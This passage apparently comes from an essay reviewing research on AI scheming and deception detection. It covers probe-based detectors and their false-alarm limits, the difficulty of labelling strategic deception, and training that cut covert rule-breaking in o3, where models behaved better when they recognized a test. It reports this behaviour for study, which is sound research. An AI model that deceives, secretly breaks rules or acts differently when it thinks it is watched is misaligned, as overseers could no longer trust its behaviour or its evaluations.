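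In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that both fields attributed human traits too readily, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. Their criticism means that a striking transcript is weak evidence of scheming until researchers have ruled out simpler explanations, such as the model following a hint in the prompt, but it doesn't show that models never scheme.

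Deception detectors are also trained on something like posed expressions. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on a model's internal activity after telling it to be honest or deceptive, or giving it simple roles to play. In more realistic tests, the classifiers caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat. They detect deception much more reliably than scowls indicate anger. But if one answer in a thousand were deceptive, only about 9% of the alarms would be correct.

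Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest in the strategic sense that matters for safety, and that the proposed workarounds are useful but insufficient. Without such examples, a detector might match its labels almost perfectly while responding to instructed lying or role-play rather than strategic deception.

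Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, measured a more descriptive category, "covert actions" such as secretly breaking a rule, as a proxy for scheming. Training reduced the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but models behaved better when they recognized a test, so part of the fall may reflect that awareness. The word "secretly" still implies a judgement about the model's purpose. A more descriptive codebook would record which rule the model broke, whether it told the user and whether its reasoning referred to being caught. The annotator's opinion on whether the model was scheming would go in a separate column.
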